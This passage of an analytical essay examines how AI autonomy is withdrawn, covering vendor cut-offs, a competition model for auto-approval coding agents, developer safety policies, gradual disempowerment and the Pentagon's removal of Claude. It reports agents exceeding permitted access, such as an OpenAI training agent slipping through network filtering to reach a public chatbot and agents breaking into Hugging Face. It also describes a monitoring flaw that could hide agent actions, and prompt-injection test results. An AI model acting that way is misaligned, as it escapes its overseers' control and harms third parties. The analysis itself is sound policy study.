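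| Third-party cookies in Chrome | Up to 2 years at first | Temporary exemptions during the 2024 test | Abandoned after 5 years and 3 months |
| Drift's access to Salesforce | None | None | Immediate |
| Claude subscriptions for OpenClaw | About 1 day | One-time credit; paid use continued | About 1 day |
| Claude subscriptions for the Agent SDK | 33 days | Monthly credit planned | Paused on the starting date |
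| OpenAI's models in Cursor | 76 days | Users' own API keys | Reversed after 96 days |
| GPT-5 and related models | 6 months | OpenAI recommended replacements | Due after 6 months |

Contested cases get more attention than routine ones, so this list probably makes revocation look harder than it usually is. Even in these cases, companies completed some cut-offs within days. Companies that rely on an agent's permissions can make revocation slower and more expensive, but they can't block it.

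The number of dependants matters less than their power to delay or prevent the withdrawal of permissions. Hundreds of organisations could not keep Drift connected, while a handful of large companies got extra time from Facebook. Many small dependants may still have influence if they pay the company withdrawing the permissions, as Anthropic's subscribers did.

Something that other companies' software relies on is easier to withdraw when they have a ready substitute, because they lose less. Software that calls GPT-5 will fail after the model's retirement date unless somebody edits it, but most programs need only a new model name and a few changed settings. An agent's autonomy is harder to replace, because the accounting firm in the earlier example would need a person to watch the approval queue.

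Whether a company withdraws access may depend most on what it gains by doing so. Facebook cut off Vine in a day because Vine belonged to a competitor, and Anthropic's April change reduced the load on its servers. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that leaving Cursor would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. OpenAI then reversed its decision, so a competitive gain evidently isn't always enough. A vendor that removes a risky permission mainly to protect outsiders has less to gain than any of these companies had, and so less reason to resist its customers' complaints.

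The law still imposes few duties to third parties. The Next Web points out that European rules have let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice since September 2025, but do not protect customers whose provider withdraws. Nobody has ruled on whether the rules cover access to AI models. The notice that Cursor's users received was given under a contract they had never seen. A government that uses a product such as Palantir's Maven, which is built on another company's model, could face the same difficulty.

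Stronger duties would help these users, but they could also delay a withdrawal made for safety. The British regulator intervened over Chrome because a change presented as protecting users might also favour the company making it, and the same concern could apply to AI agents. If a vendor stopped other companies' agents from sending mail without approval but let its own agent keep doing so, it would have trouble convincing a regulator that safety was the reason.

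## How does competition discourage a company from withdrawing autonomy?

A vendor that restricts its agent may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each vendor's best choice depends on what the other does.

### Two vendors and one feature

Suppose two vendors sell coding agents that can run commands without asking the programmer. Each can keep this feature or restrict it so that the agent must ask first. If both restrict it, each earns 10 a month. If both keep it, each earns 8, because the feature costs money to run and wins no customers when both offer it. (Anthropic, for example, stopped charging its individual and Team subscribers in August 2026 for the extra computing that auto mode's classifier uses.) If only one restricts it, some of that vendor's customers leave, so it earns 4 and its rival earns 13.

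| What a vendor earns | If its rival restricts | If its rival keeps the feature |
|---|---|---|
| By restricting | 10 | 4 |
| By keeping the feature | 13 | 8 |

If its rival restricts the feature, a vendor earns 13 by keeping it and 10 by restricting it. If the rival keeps the feature, the vendor earns 8 by keeping it and 4 by restricting it. Keeping the feature earns more in both cases, so neither vendor restricts it first. In this prisoner's dilemma, each vendor earns 8, although both would earn 10 if they both restricted the feature.

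Now suppose that a vendor that keeps the feature also bears an incident cost, *c*, each month for refunds, lawsuits and lost trust when its agent does damage. Keeping the feature then earns 13 − *c* if the rival restricts and 8 − *c* if it doesn't, while restricting earns 9 and 4 in the same two cases. If *c* is more than 4, the vendor earns more by restricting, whatever the rival does.

If *c* is between 3 and 4, each vendor earns more by doing what the other does. At 3.5, a vendor whose rival restricts the feature earns 10 by restricting it too and 9.5 by keeping it. If the rival keeps the feature, the vendor earns 4.5 by keeping it too and 4 by restricting it. A believable promise from one vendor to restrict would then be enough to persuade the other. If *c* is below 3, a promise isn't enough, because each vendor would gain by breaking it.

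A cost counts towards *c* only if the vendor would avoid it by restricting its agents. If an agent deletes a customer's database and the customer bears the loss, the vendor has little new reason to restrict them. The same is true if the news makes buyers distrust every vendor's agents, including those that ask before acting.

### Why additions spread and removals don't

The same earnings explain why competition can push vendors to add the feature but not to remove it. Suppose both vendors restrict the feature and one then introduces it. The other's earnings fall from 10 to 4, and it can raise them to 8 by matching, so it quickly does. Now suppose both have the feature and one removes it. The other's earnings rise from 8 to 13, and matching the removal would cut them to 10, so it keeps the feature.

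A patient vendor might restrict the feature anyway and hope that its rival follows. It would lose 4 a month while alone and gain 2 a month once the rival joined. If that took three months, the vendor would have lost 12 and need another six months to recover it. The rival has a reason to join only if it expects the vendor to restore the feature otherwise, which would cut the rival's earnings to 8. By the time the vendor restored it, some of the customers who left may have rebuilt their work around the rival's agent.

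Vendors can also withdraw only some autonomy. Suppose a vendor could block just the most dangerous commands, and this would cost it 1 a month in lost sales instead of 4. It would gain from the block, even if no competitor did the same, if the block saved more than 1 a month in incident costs. Competition should therefore discourage broad withdrawals much more than narrow ones.

### The record of coding agents

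Coding agents are a good test because several companies sell similar products and announce changes publicly. By the end of June 2025, Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each had a setting that let the agent run commands without asking each time. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI added modes in which an AI reviews risky actions in place of the user.

| Date | Product | Change |
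|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Cursor | Users can already turn on "YOLO mode", which runs commands without asking |
| April 2025 | Codex CLI | Launches with a "full auto" setting, which confines the agent to a sandbox (an isolated part of the computer) |
| June 2025 | Gemini CLI | Launches with an option that approves every action |
| March 2026 | Claude Code | Preview of auto mode |
| 23 April 2026 | Codex | Auto-review |
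| 7 August 2026 | Codex CLI | A single command-line option turns on Auto-review |
| 14 August 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes the default on most plans |

OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review about a month after Anthropic previewed auto mode. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex users previously had to choose between a default mode that often asked for approval and a full-access mode with little oversight. With Auto-review, a separate agent decides whether Codex may take an action that would cross its sandbox boundary.

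A month is short enough to suggest that vendors match each other's additions quickly. But it may be too short for OpenAI to have started work only after seeing auto mode, and both companies may have responded to the same improvement in their models. The timing of the August releases raises the same doubt. The new Codex option reached users on 7 August, the day Anthropic announced its change of default, but Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.147.0-alpha.6* (2026) shows it in a trial version four days earlier, so OpenAI can't have added it in response to the announcement.

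A vendor that went back to manual approval alone would burden its customers with many more approval requests. According to OpenAI, Codex stops for a person's approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. A programmer who now sees one request a week would see about 40 every working day. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, although the people who chose it may already have been more productive.

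None of these vendors has clearly removed a low-approval mode and left its users with only manual approval. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports the closest case, the end of OpenAI's old "full auto" option. The same release added an option for Auto-review, so OpenAI probably replaced one route to fewer approvals with another. The release also stopped the agent from using credentials in projects that the user has not marked as trusted. This withdraws some autonomy, but it affects few tasks and protects users from theft. Anthropic's rule that its classifier must never let Claude send passwords to outsiders is similarly narrow.

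The record therefore supports the claim that competition pushes vendors to add autonomy, but not the claim that it discourages them from withdrawing it. Vendors added similar features within months of each other, but none has tried a broad removal, so nobody knows how many customers it would lose. Programmers can change tools quickly, as those in He and colleagues' study did when they left Cursor, but there is no sign that they left because Cursor had restricted anything.

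### Competing to make autonomy safer

Vendors also compete on safety. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it published a comparison with Codex that it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, a testing company. The test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. When Codex had full access and no reviewer, 19.03% succeeded.

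Anthropic paid for the test and chose to publish it, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before. The test left out protections that both vendors build into their browser products. Even if the figures are right, most of the gap must come from the models themselves rather than from auto mode, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with permission checks bypassed.

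A comparison like this gives OpenAI a good reason to improve its reviewer, which would benefit its customers. But both products compared let the agent work without a person's approval. Competition to improve these checks lowers *c*, which weakens each vendor's reason to restrict the feature. If better checks cut *c* from 5 to 2, for example, two vendors that would each have restricted the feature will now both keep it. Customers may be better off if the checks prevent the harm. The outcome is worse if the remaining harm falls mostly on outsiders, whose losses *c* does not include.

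### How safety policies treat rivals

The companies that build the most capable models face the same problem when they decide whether to train or release one. Their safety policies deal with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, not permission prompts, but they show how each company plans to respond to a less careful rival.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

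Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says this situation has not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do.

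Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on its competitors. They apply to models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

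In the two-vendor game, a developer that promises to match careful rivals accepts a payoff of 10 when it could get 13. Two developers that both made this promise could hold each other to restricting autonomy. But if each waits for strong evidence about the other, neither restricts first, and one careless competitor is enough to release both from the promise. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it also remains free to pause in other circumstances, though it has not promised to.

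GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, gives a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold could trigger very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the earlier promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for developers to coordinate with each other and with governments in the future. His objection matters for the game because, when *c* is between 3 and 4, a vendor will restrict first only if it can believe its rival's promise.

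OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

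These conditions do limit OpenAI, but they set its minimum safeguards relative to the rival's. If a careless 
developer's safeguards rated 2 on a scale of 10, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 3 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet after a rival's release, because one more poorly protected system adds less to a danger that already exists. The clause can also raise OpenAI's minimum, since OpenAI would have to stay more protective than a rival that improved its safeguards.

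OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. A less careful rival could avoid that overhead.

Developers have nevertheless held back on their own. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It now wants common standards so that careful developers are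 not at a disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A vendor that preferred joint restriction but disliked restricting alone would ask for such standards. The pauses show that competition can put a company at a disadvantage for restraining itself without preventing it from doing so.

### Competition across a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI can do these things more cheaply, organisations that replace people will tend to outcompete those that don't. A government funded by taxes on automated firms needs its citizens' consent less, as is already true of some governments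 funded by oil. The changes also reinforce each other, since firms that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it.

People could lose so much influence that they can't get it back, even if no AI seizes power and each decision to replace people with AI is reasonable for the organisation that makes it. A firm that returned work to people would pay the full cost itself and barely change the overall trend. This is harder to escape than the two-vendor game because thousands of firms would have to restrict AI together, and many of the people who lose influence have no part in the decisions.

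The argument is qualitative and doesn't show how fast influence would decline or how likely the final outcome is. One objection is that people could use trustworthy AI to protect their interests, for example to understand a proposed law or organise against it. Voters could also tax automated firms and share the proceeds. These remedies are much easier to adopt while governments still depend on voters, so the objection is strongest if people act early.

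RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, describes an attempt to make this kind of loss measurable. Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon based a model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. The model tracks the people and AI systems in "decisive coalitions", groups that can settle a question if their members agree.

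For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, and there are ten ways to choose three. If an AI takes one seat, four of the ten groups still consist only of people. If AIs take two seats, only one group does. Once AIs hold three seats, people need at least one AI's vote to decide anything, and the AIs can decide every question on their own.

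Boudreaux calls this route AI enfranchisement. People can also lose control through disenfranchisement, when automation removes them from a decision altogether, or through agenda control, when an AI has no vote but determines which options people see. If an AI cuts a list of 50 suppliers to three, an all-human committee cannot choose the other 47. Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle because people would not know what they had missed. In the experiment described earlier, the analysts mostly chose whichever option Claude Code favoured, which suggests that a recommendation can have a similar effect even when people can see the alternatives.

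The model has an end state in which people can't recover their influence. Boudreaux gives three reasons: AIs in control might not hand power back, people might lack the skills to take over, and removing AIs from so many decisions would be costly and complex. The invoice firm also faces lost skills and the cost of removal. The possibility that AIs might refuse to hand power back is much more speculative, and it matters only if they already hold the deciding votes.

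Boudreaux suggests measuring how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how broad the AI's authority is. These measures are sensible, but a low override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate for permission prompts. Counting who takes part in a decision also doesn't show whether the decision serves the people it affects. A human committee can decide badly, and an AI with a deciding vote might sometimes do better. The model is therefore better for tracking a loss of control than for showing that the loss does harm.

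### When restraint pays

Competition can also reward a company for being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts that commercial competition drives a "race to the bottom" but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures. He also says the effect is stronger when the leading company sets the example, so few companies might copy a smaller vendor that restricted its agent. Amodei also proposes legislation, which suggests that he doesn't expect example alone to be enough.

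Liability works more directly, by raising *c*. Suppose an agent causes losses of 10 a month and its vendor bears 3 of them. The vendor will keep the feature, but if the law made it bear 5, it would restrict the agent regardless of what its rival did. In the European Union, a revised directive on product liability treats software as a product from 9 December 2026, so people can claim compensation when defective software injures them or damages their private property. The directive doesn't cover a business's purely financial losses, so the invoice firm could not use it to recover money that its agent had paid to a forger. The firm would have to rely on its contract, and software contracts commonly limit what the vendor owes.

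Insurers could encourage firms to limit AI autonomy by charging less when a person approves large payments, but some have moved towards refusing to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for American insurers, has allowed them to exclude claims that arise from generative AI. A firm without cover must pay for its agent's mistakes itself, so it has more reason to want a person to approve payments again. This puts pressure on the vendor only if the firm asks for this change or switches to another vendor.

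Large customers already get more cautious terms. Anthropic did not make auto mode the default for Enterprise plans or for cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, and OpenAI lets each enterprise customise the policy that Auto-review applies. Because vendors can offer customers different settings, a cautious bank can keep manual approval without changing vendor, and the vendor loses nothing by allowing it. This makes it easier for the bank to withdraw autonomy, but it does not protect people harmed by a less cautious customer's agent. It also lets the vendor avoid deciding whether to restrict the feature for everyone.

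Companies that can keep manual approval do not always do so. Garner Health set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto adopted auto mode because engineers who were tired of prompts had begun to bypass permission checks entirely. Auto mode was the more cautious option for Gusto, and a vendor that withdrew it could have pushed those engineers back to working without checks.

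## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn or restricted?

In 2026 the US Department of Defense set out to remove one company's AI from all its work within six months. The removal took longer than planned, and people involved told reporters what slowed it down.

### The order to stop using Claude

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Palantir had built Claude into Maven, the department's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts used Claude there to interpret large amounts of material and identify possible military targets. Many people in the department also used Claude Code to write software.

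Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The defence department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply chain risk and gave his department six months to phase out its products. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that a formal order followed on 6 March, when the department's chief information officer told it to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by 2 September.

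The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, so the department had to remove Claude while using it in a war. Futurism's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It* reports that military commanders told the Washington Post they would keep Claude until they had a viable replacement, whatever the president ordered. They evidently thought losing it mid-campaign was a greater danger than the one Hegseth had described.

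### Why staff delayed

About three weeks after the announcement, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a report that Air Force Times carried. Many were reluctant to give Claude up because they thought it was better than the alternatives. One contractor said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, and that IT staff hated the order because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows, and developers didn't want to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

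Others delayed because they expected the dispute to end. One federal agency planned to go slowly and bet on a settlement before the deadline. The invoice firm waited for its vendor's update for the same reason. The bet was reasonable, since the outcome stayed uncertain for months. A court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the department on 25 September in a separate case, as MeriTalk reports. But if every office makes the same bet, the department as a whole makes little progress.

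METR could not make its volunteers work without AI, but the order had some force at the Pentagon. One official there told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but also called the change wasteful. People who think an order is wasteful may obey it as slowly as they can, and a manager who orders a return to manual approval may get the same response.

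### What took the time

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that removing one model and installing another was simple. But Maven also used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and one of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Any replacement model also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network, where even installing Microsoft Office takes months, according to Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official.

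Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The department says it finished in just over seven, so his estimate was too pessimistic for the department as a whole, though it may have been right for particular systems under normal procedures. The department had unusual reasons to hurry and, unlike a bank that answers to an outside regulator, could speed up its own approvals.

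The defence company Lockheed Martin expected much less trouble. It said it would look for other suppliers and predicted "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single vendor, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. Lockheed needed to reassure its largest customer, but its forecast is plausible because a company that already uses several models has fewer prompts and procedures that only work with one of them.

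### Conflicting accounts of the end

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off the company's products. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the department would finish by the end of the month. On 5 October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

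In reply to a question from the BBC, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's AI tools, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reposted by MyJoyOnline. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. They considered it critical for sorting through large amounts of information, and several said that people had used it through Maven.

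The accounts agree that the department missed its deadline and that some use continued into September, but they are hard to reconcile on Maven. Perhaps Palantir had changed the model that most Maven users saw, while some offices kept older workflows that still called Claude. Or the BBC's sources may have been describing Maven earlier in the year, since the BBC didn't say exactly when Maven users last had Claude. Michael had a reason to make the move look easy, and he told reporters that it had "been great". Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and some were contractors who may have preferred Claude. Kahn, who spoke on the record, took the delay as a sign that such systems are "not just plug and play".

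The department's claim to have stopped entirely is also open to some doubt. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities" and not for its supply chain. His answer doesn't rule out other uses, such as finding weaknesses in software with Anthropic's Mythos models. Michael had described Mythos in May as a separate national security matter.

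The department probably moved most of its work within six or seven months, and moved its most valued uses last. Officially, the move took 220 days from Hegseth's announcement, 33 days more than the formal order allowed.

### A new supplier for the same work

The Pentagon changed vendors. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department's classified networks. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by 1 May the department had also agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

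There is one report of work going back to people. An official told Reuters in March that staff were using Microsoft Excel to do some tasks by hand that Claude had done before, such as searching large sets of data. This was early in the phase-out, and nobody has reported that it lasted. Otherwise, the department seems to have used more AI as it removed Claude. In July, its instructors were teaching sailors to build agents. One official told Vincent that he would not accept any product his team hadn't run through AI at least once.

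The case can't show much about withdrawing autonomy, partly because Claude had little of it there. Kahn described the military's use as closer to a chatbot than an independent agent, with no connection to weapons. Hegseth also banned Claude because Anthropic limited what the department could do with AI. He wanted fewer restrictions on it, whereas a firm that restores its clerk's approval wants more. (OpenAI later amended its own agreement to add protections against surveillance, so the replacement may not have been much less restricted.)

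The department's experience suggests how slow a real withdrawal could be. It needed seven months, even though it kept its analysts and other companies could supply an AI that did much the same job. An organisation that had to hire and train people to replace the AI would probably need longer. Restoring only an approval step might take much less time, because the organisation could keep the model, prompts and workflows.

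Changing vendors can also temporarily weaken human control. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, worried that people who had learned to look for Claude's typical mistakes would miss the different ones its replacement made. If a firm changes the model behind its invoice agent, the clerk who checks the agent's work will probably be worse at it for some weeks, even if the new model is better.

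### OpenAI stops its own agents

OpenAI came closer to withdrawing autonomy in September 2026, when it paused tool use by its most capable models in its own research. It did so because of an incident on 20 September involving an agent in training. The agent had to find information about a person using a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it wrote code to query other search engines. Those attempts failed, but it later found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and reached a public chatbot.

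OpenAI stopped that training run. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running an existing model. OpenAI would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses.

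OpenAI resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Tribune counts the 11 days from the incident itself, when OpenAI had stopped only one run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* dates the decision to halt development to Friday 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted only six days. The public did not learn that the pause had ended until 23 October, so for three weeks people who cited it as an example of restraint were citing a pause that was already over.

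Customers seem to have lost very little. The term "internal inference" suggests that the pause covered OpenAI's own use of its models and not the products it sold. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Hits Pause* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, while training was paused. OpenAI held back a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Nobody outside OpenAI had yet built anything on Astra, so customers missed the improvements they had hoped for but lost nothing they were already using.

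During the pause, nobody at OpenAI took over the agents' tasks, so the work stopped. OpenAI could accept this because a training run can wait a week. The Pentagon could not stop sorting intelligence for a week in the middle of a war, and the invoice firm could not stop paying its suppliers for a month. A short pause therefore shows as little about dependence on AI as a short outage does.

OpenAI also used agents to end the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and that the agents found previously unknown software flaws. These agents may have been less capable than the models OpenAI had paused. Using them was probably the right choice, even though an agent had just escaped, because they found real weaknesses. But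 it also means that OpenAI could not easily have met its own conditions without them.

Some restrictions remained in place after the pause. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, and it barred internet access when it restarted the others. For the run that caused the incident, the ban only enforced an existing rule that the agent should not have live access. Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI restarted too soon. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

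This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI wrote in August that it had immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code. It added that meeting higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

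OpenAI's procedures since the summer have made pausing more routine. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that staff must pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI has said it expects to pause again. Stopping an agent for a few days looks quite feasible for a company that controls the agent, sets its own schedule and has no customer waiting for the result.

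### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended customers' access to Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days. Harris and Cho say the US Department of Commerce reportedly imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. The dates match, so the controls probably caused the suspension.

Customers could give up Fable 5 easily. Anthropic's system card for the two models, a document about their abilities and risks, dates from 9 June, so customers had had only days to build anything that depended on Fable 5. The reported controls covered only those two models, so customers could still use the rest of the Claude family. A firm whose agent ran on Fable 5 could switch it to an older model and leave all the agent's permissions in place. The agent might then do its work less well, but people would not have to approve more of its actions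 than before.

The suspension shows that a government can interrupt access to a widely sold model at short notice and restore it within three weeks. If the controls had come a year after release, or had covered every Claude model, customers would have found it much harder to cope.

### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, appeared to regret replacing people with AI. In February 2024 it said its new assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

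Klarna kept the assistant, though many headlines called the change a reversal. The change began with a small pilot, and in November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, about 22% more than when it launched. These are the company's own figures, and the increase may partly reflect customer growth. They suggest that Klarna handed some conversations back to people while its AI took on more work overall.

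The change still made a difference to customers who wanted a person, because they, rather than the AI, could decide when one got involved. This gave them control over the cases they cared about most and left the routine ones to the AI. Human customer service is also easier to restore than many kinds of work, because the skills are common in the labour market and one new employee can take calls before the company rebuilds the rest of the department.

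Amazon may have restored human review of code changes made with AI. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that, after a series of outages, the company would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon disputed the account, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

If Amazon imposed the rule as reported, it withdrew a little of the AI's autonomy but kept using the AI to help write code. Such a rule requires senior engineers' time but no rehiring. Those engineers could easily end up approving most changes without comment, as happened with most of the extra reviews at the company that He and colleagues studied. Amazon's reply also makes the case weaker evidence about harm from AI, because the company may have tightened its reviews for reasons that had little to do with whether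 AI helped write the code.

A clearer case of withdrawal involved the driverless taxis run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise taxi then hit her and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the United States. When its cars returned to a few cities in 2024, they had human drivers. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

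Cruise did return control to human drivers. It could do so because its cars still had steering wheels and pedals, and its passengers could take ordinary taxis in the meantime. A regulator also forced the decision, so Cruise did not have to choose between safety and its market share in California. But its main rival, Waymo, kept its permits and later expanded, and driverless taxis became more common overall.

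### Protest over GPT-4o

Users can also resist losing an AI that was never granted autonomy. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without notice. Many users complained, some because they had become emotionally attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

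The GPT-4o case shows that a vendor can underestimate how much users will object, and that their objections may succeed at first but fail six months later, once most people have moved to something else. GPT-4o mostly answered questions, though, so the case is not evidence of whether people can take decisions back from an agent.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out the cut-off that OpenAI threatened and then reversed at Cursor. "Time taken" means the time needed to remove or restrict the system, plus the length of any temporary restriction.

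| What was withdrawn | Who decided | Trigger | Notice | Substitute | Time taken | Did autonomy fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | The president and defence secretary | Anthropic's limits on military use | About 6 months | Models from OpenAI, xAI and others | 220 days, officially | No, the work moved to other vendors' AI |
| Tool use by OpenAI's top models in its own research | OpenAI | An agent reached the internet | None | None; work stopped | Days; lasted 11 days at most | Yes, briefly |
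| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, probably because of export controls | Export controls | Little, if any | Other Claude models | Lasted about 18 days | Probably not |
| Approval of AI-assisted code without a senior engineer at Amazon (disputed) | Amazon | Outages | Unclear | Senior engineers | Unclear | Slightly, if the report is right |
| Some of the AI's customer service at Klarna | Klarna | Lower quality | Not needed | Human agents | Gradual, from May 2025 | For some customers, but the AI's total work grew |
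| Cruise's driverless rides | California, then Cruise | An injured pedestrian | None | Human drivers and other taxis | 2 days | Yes at Cruise, but a rival expanded |
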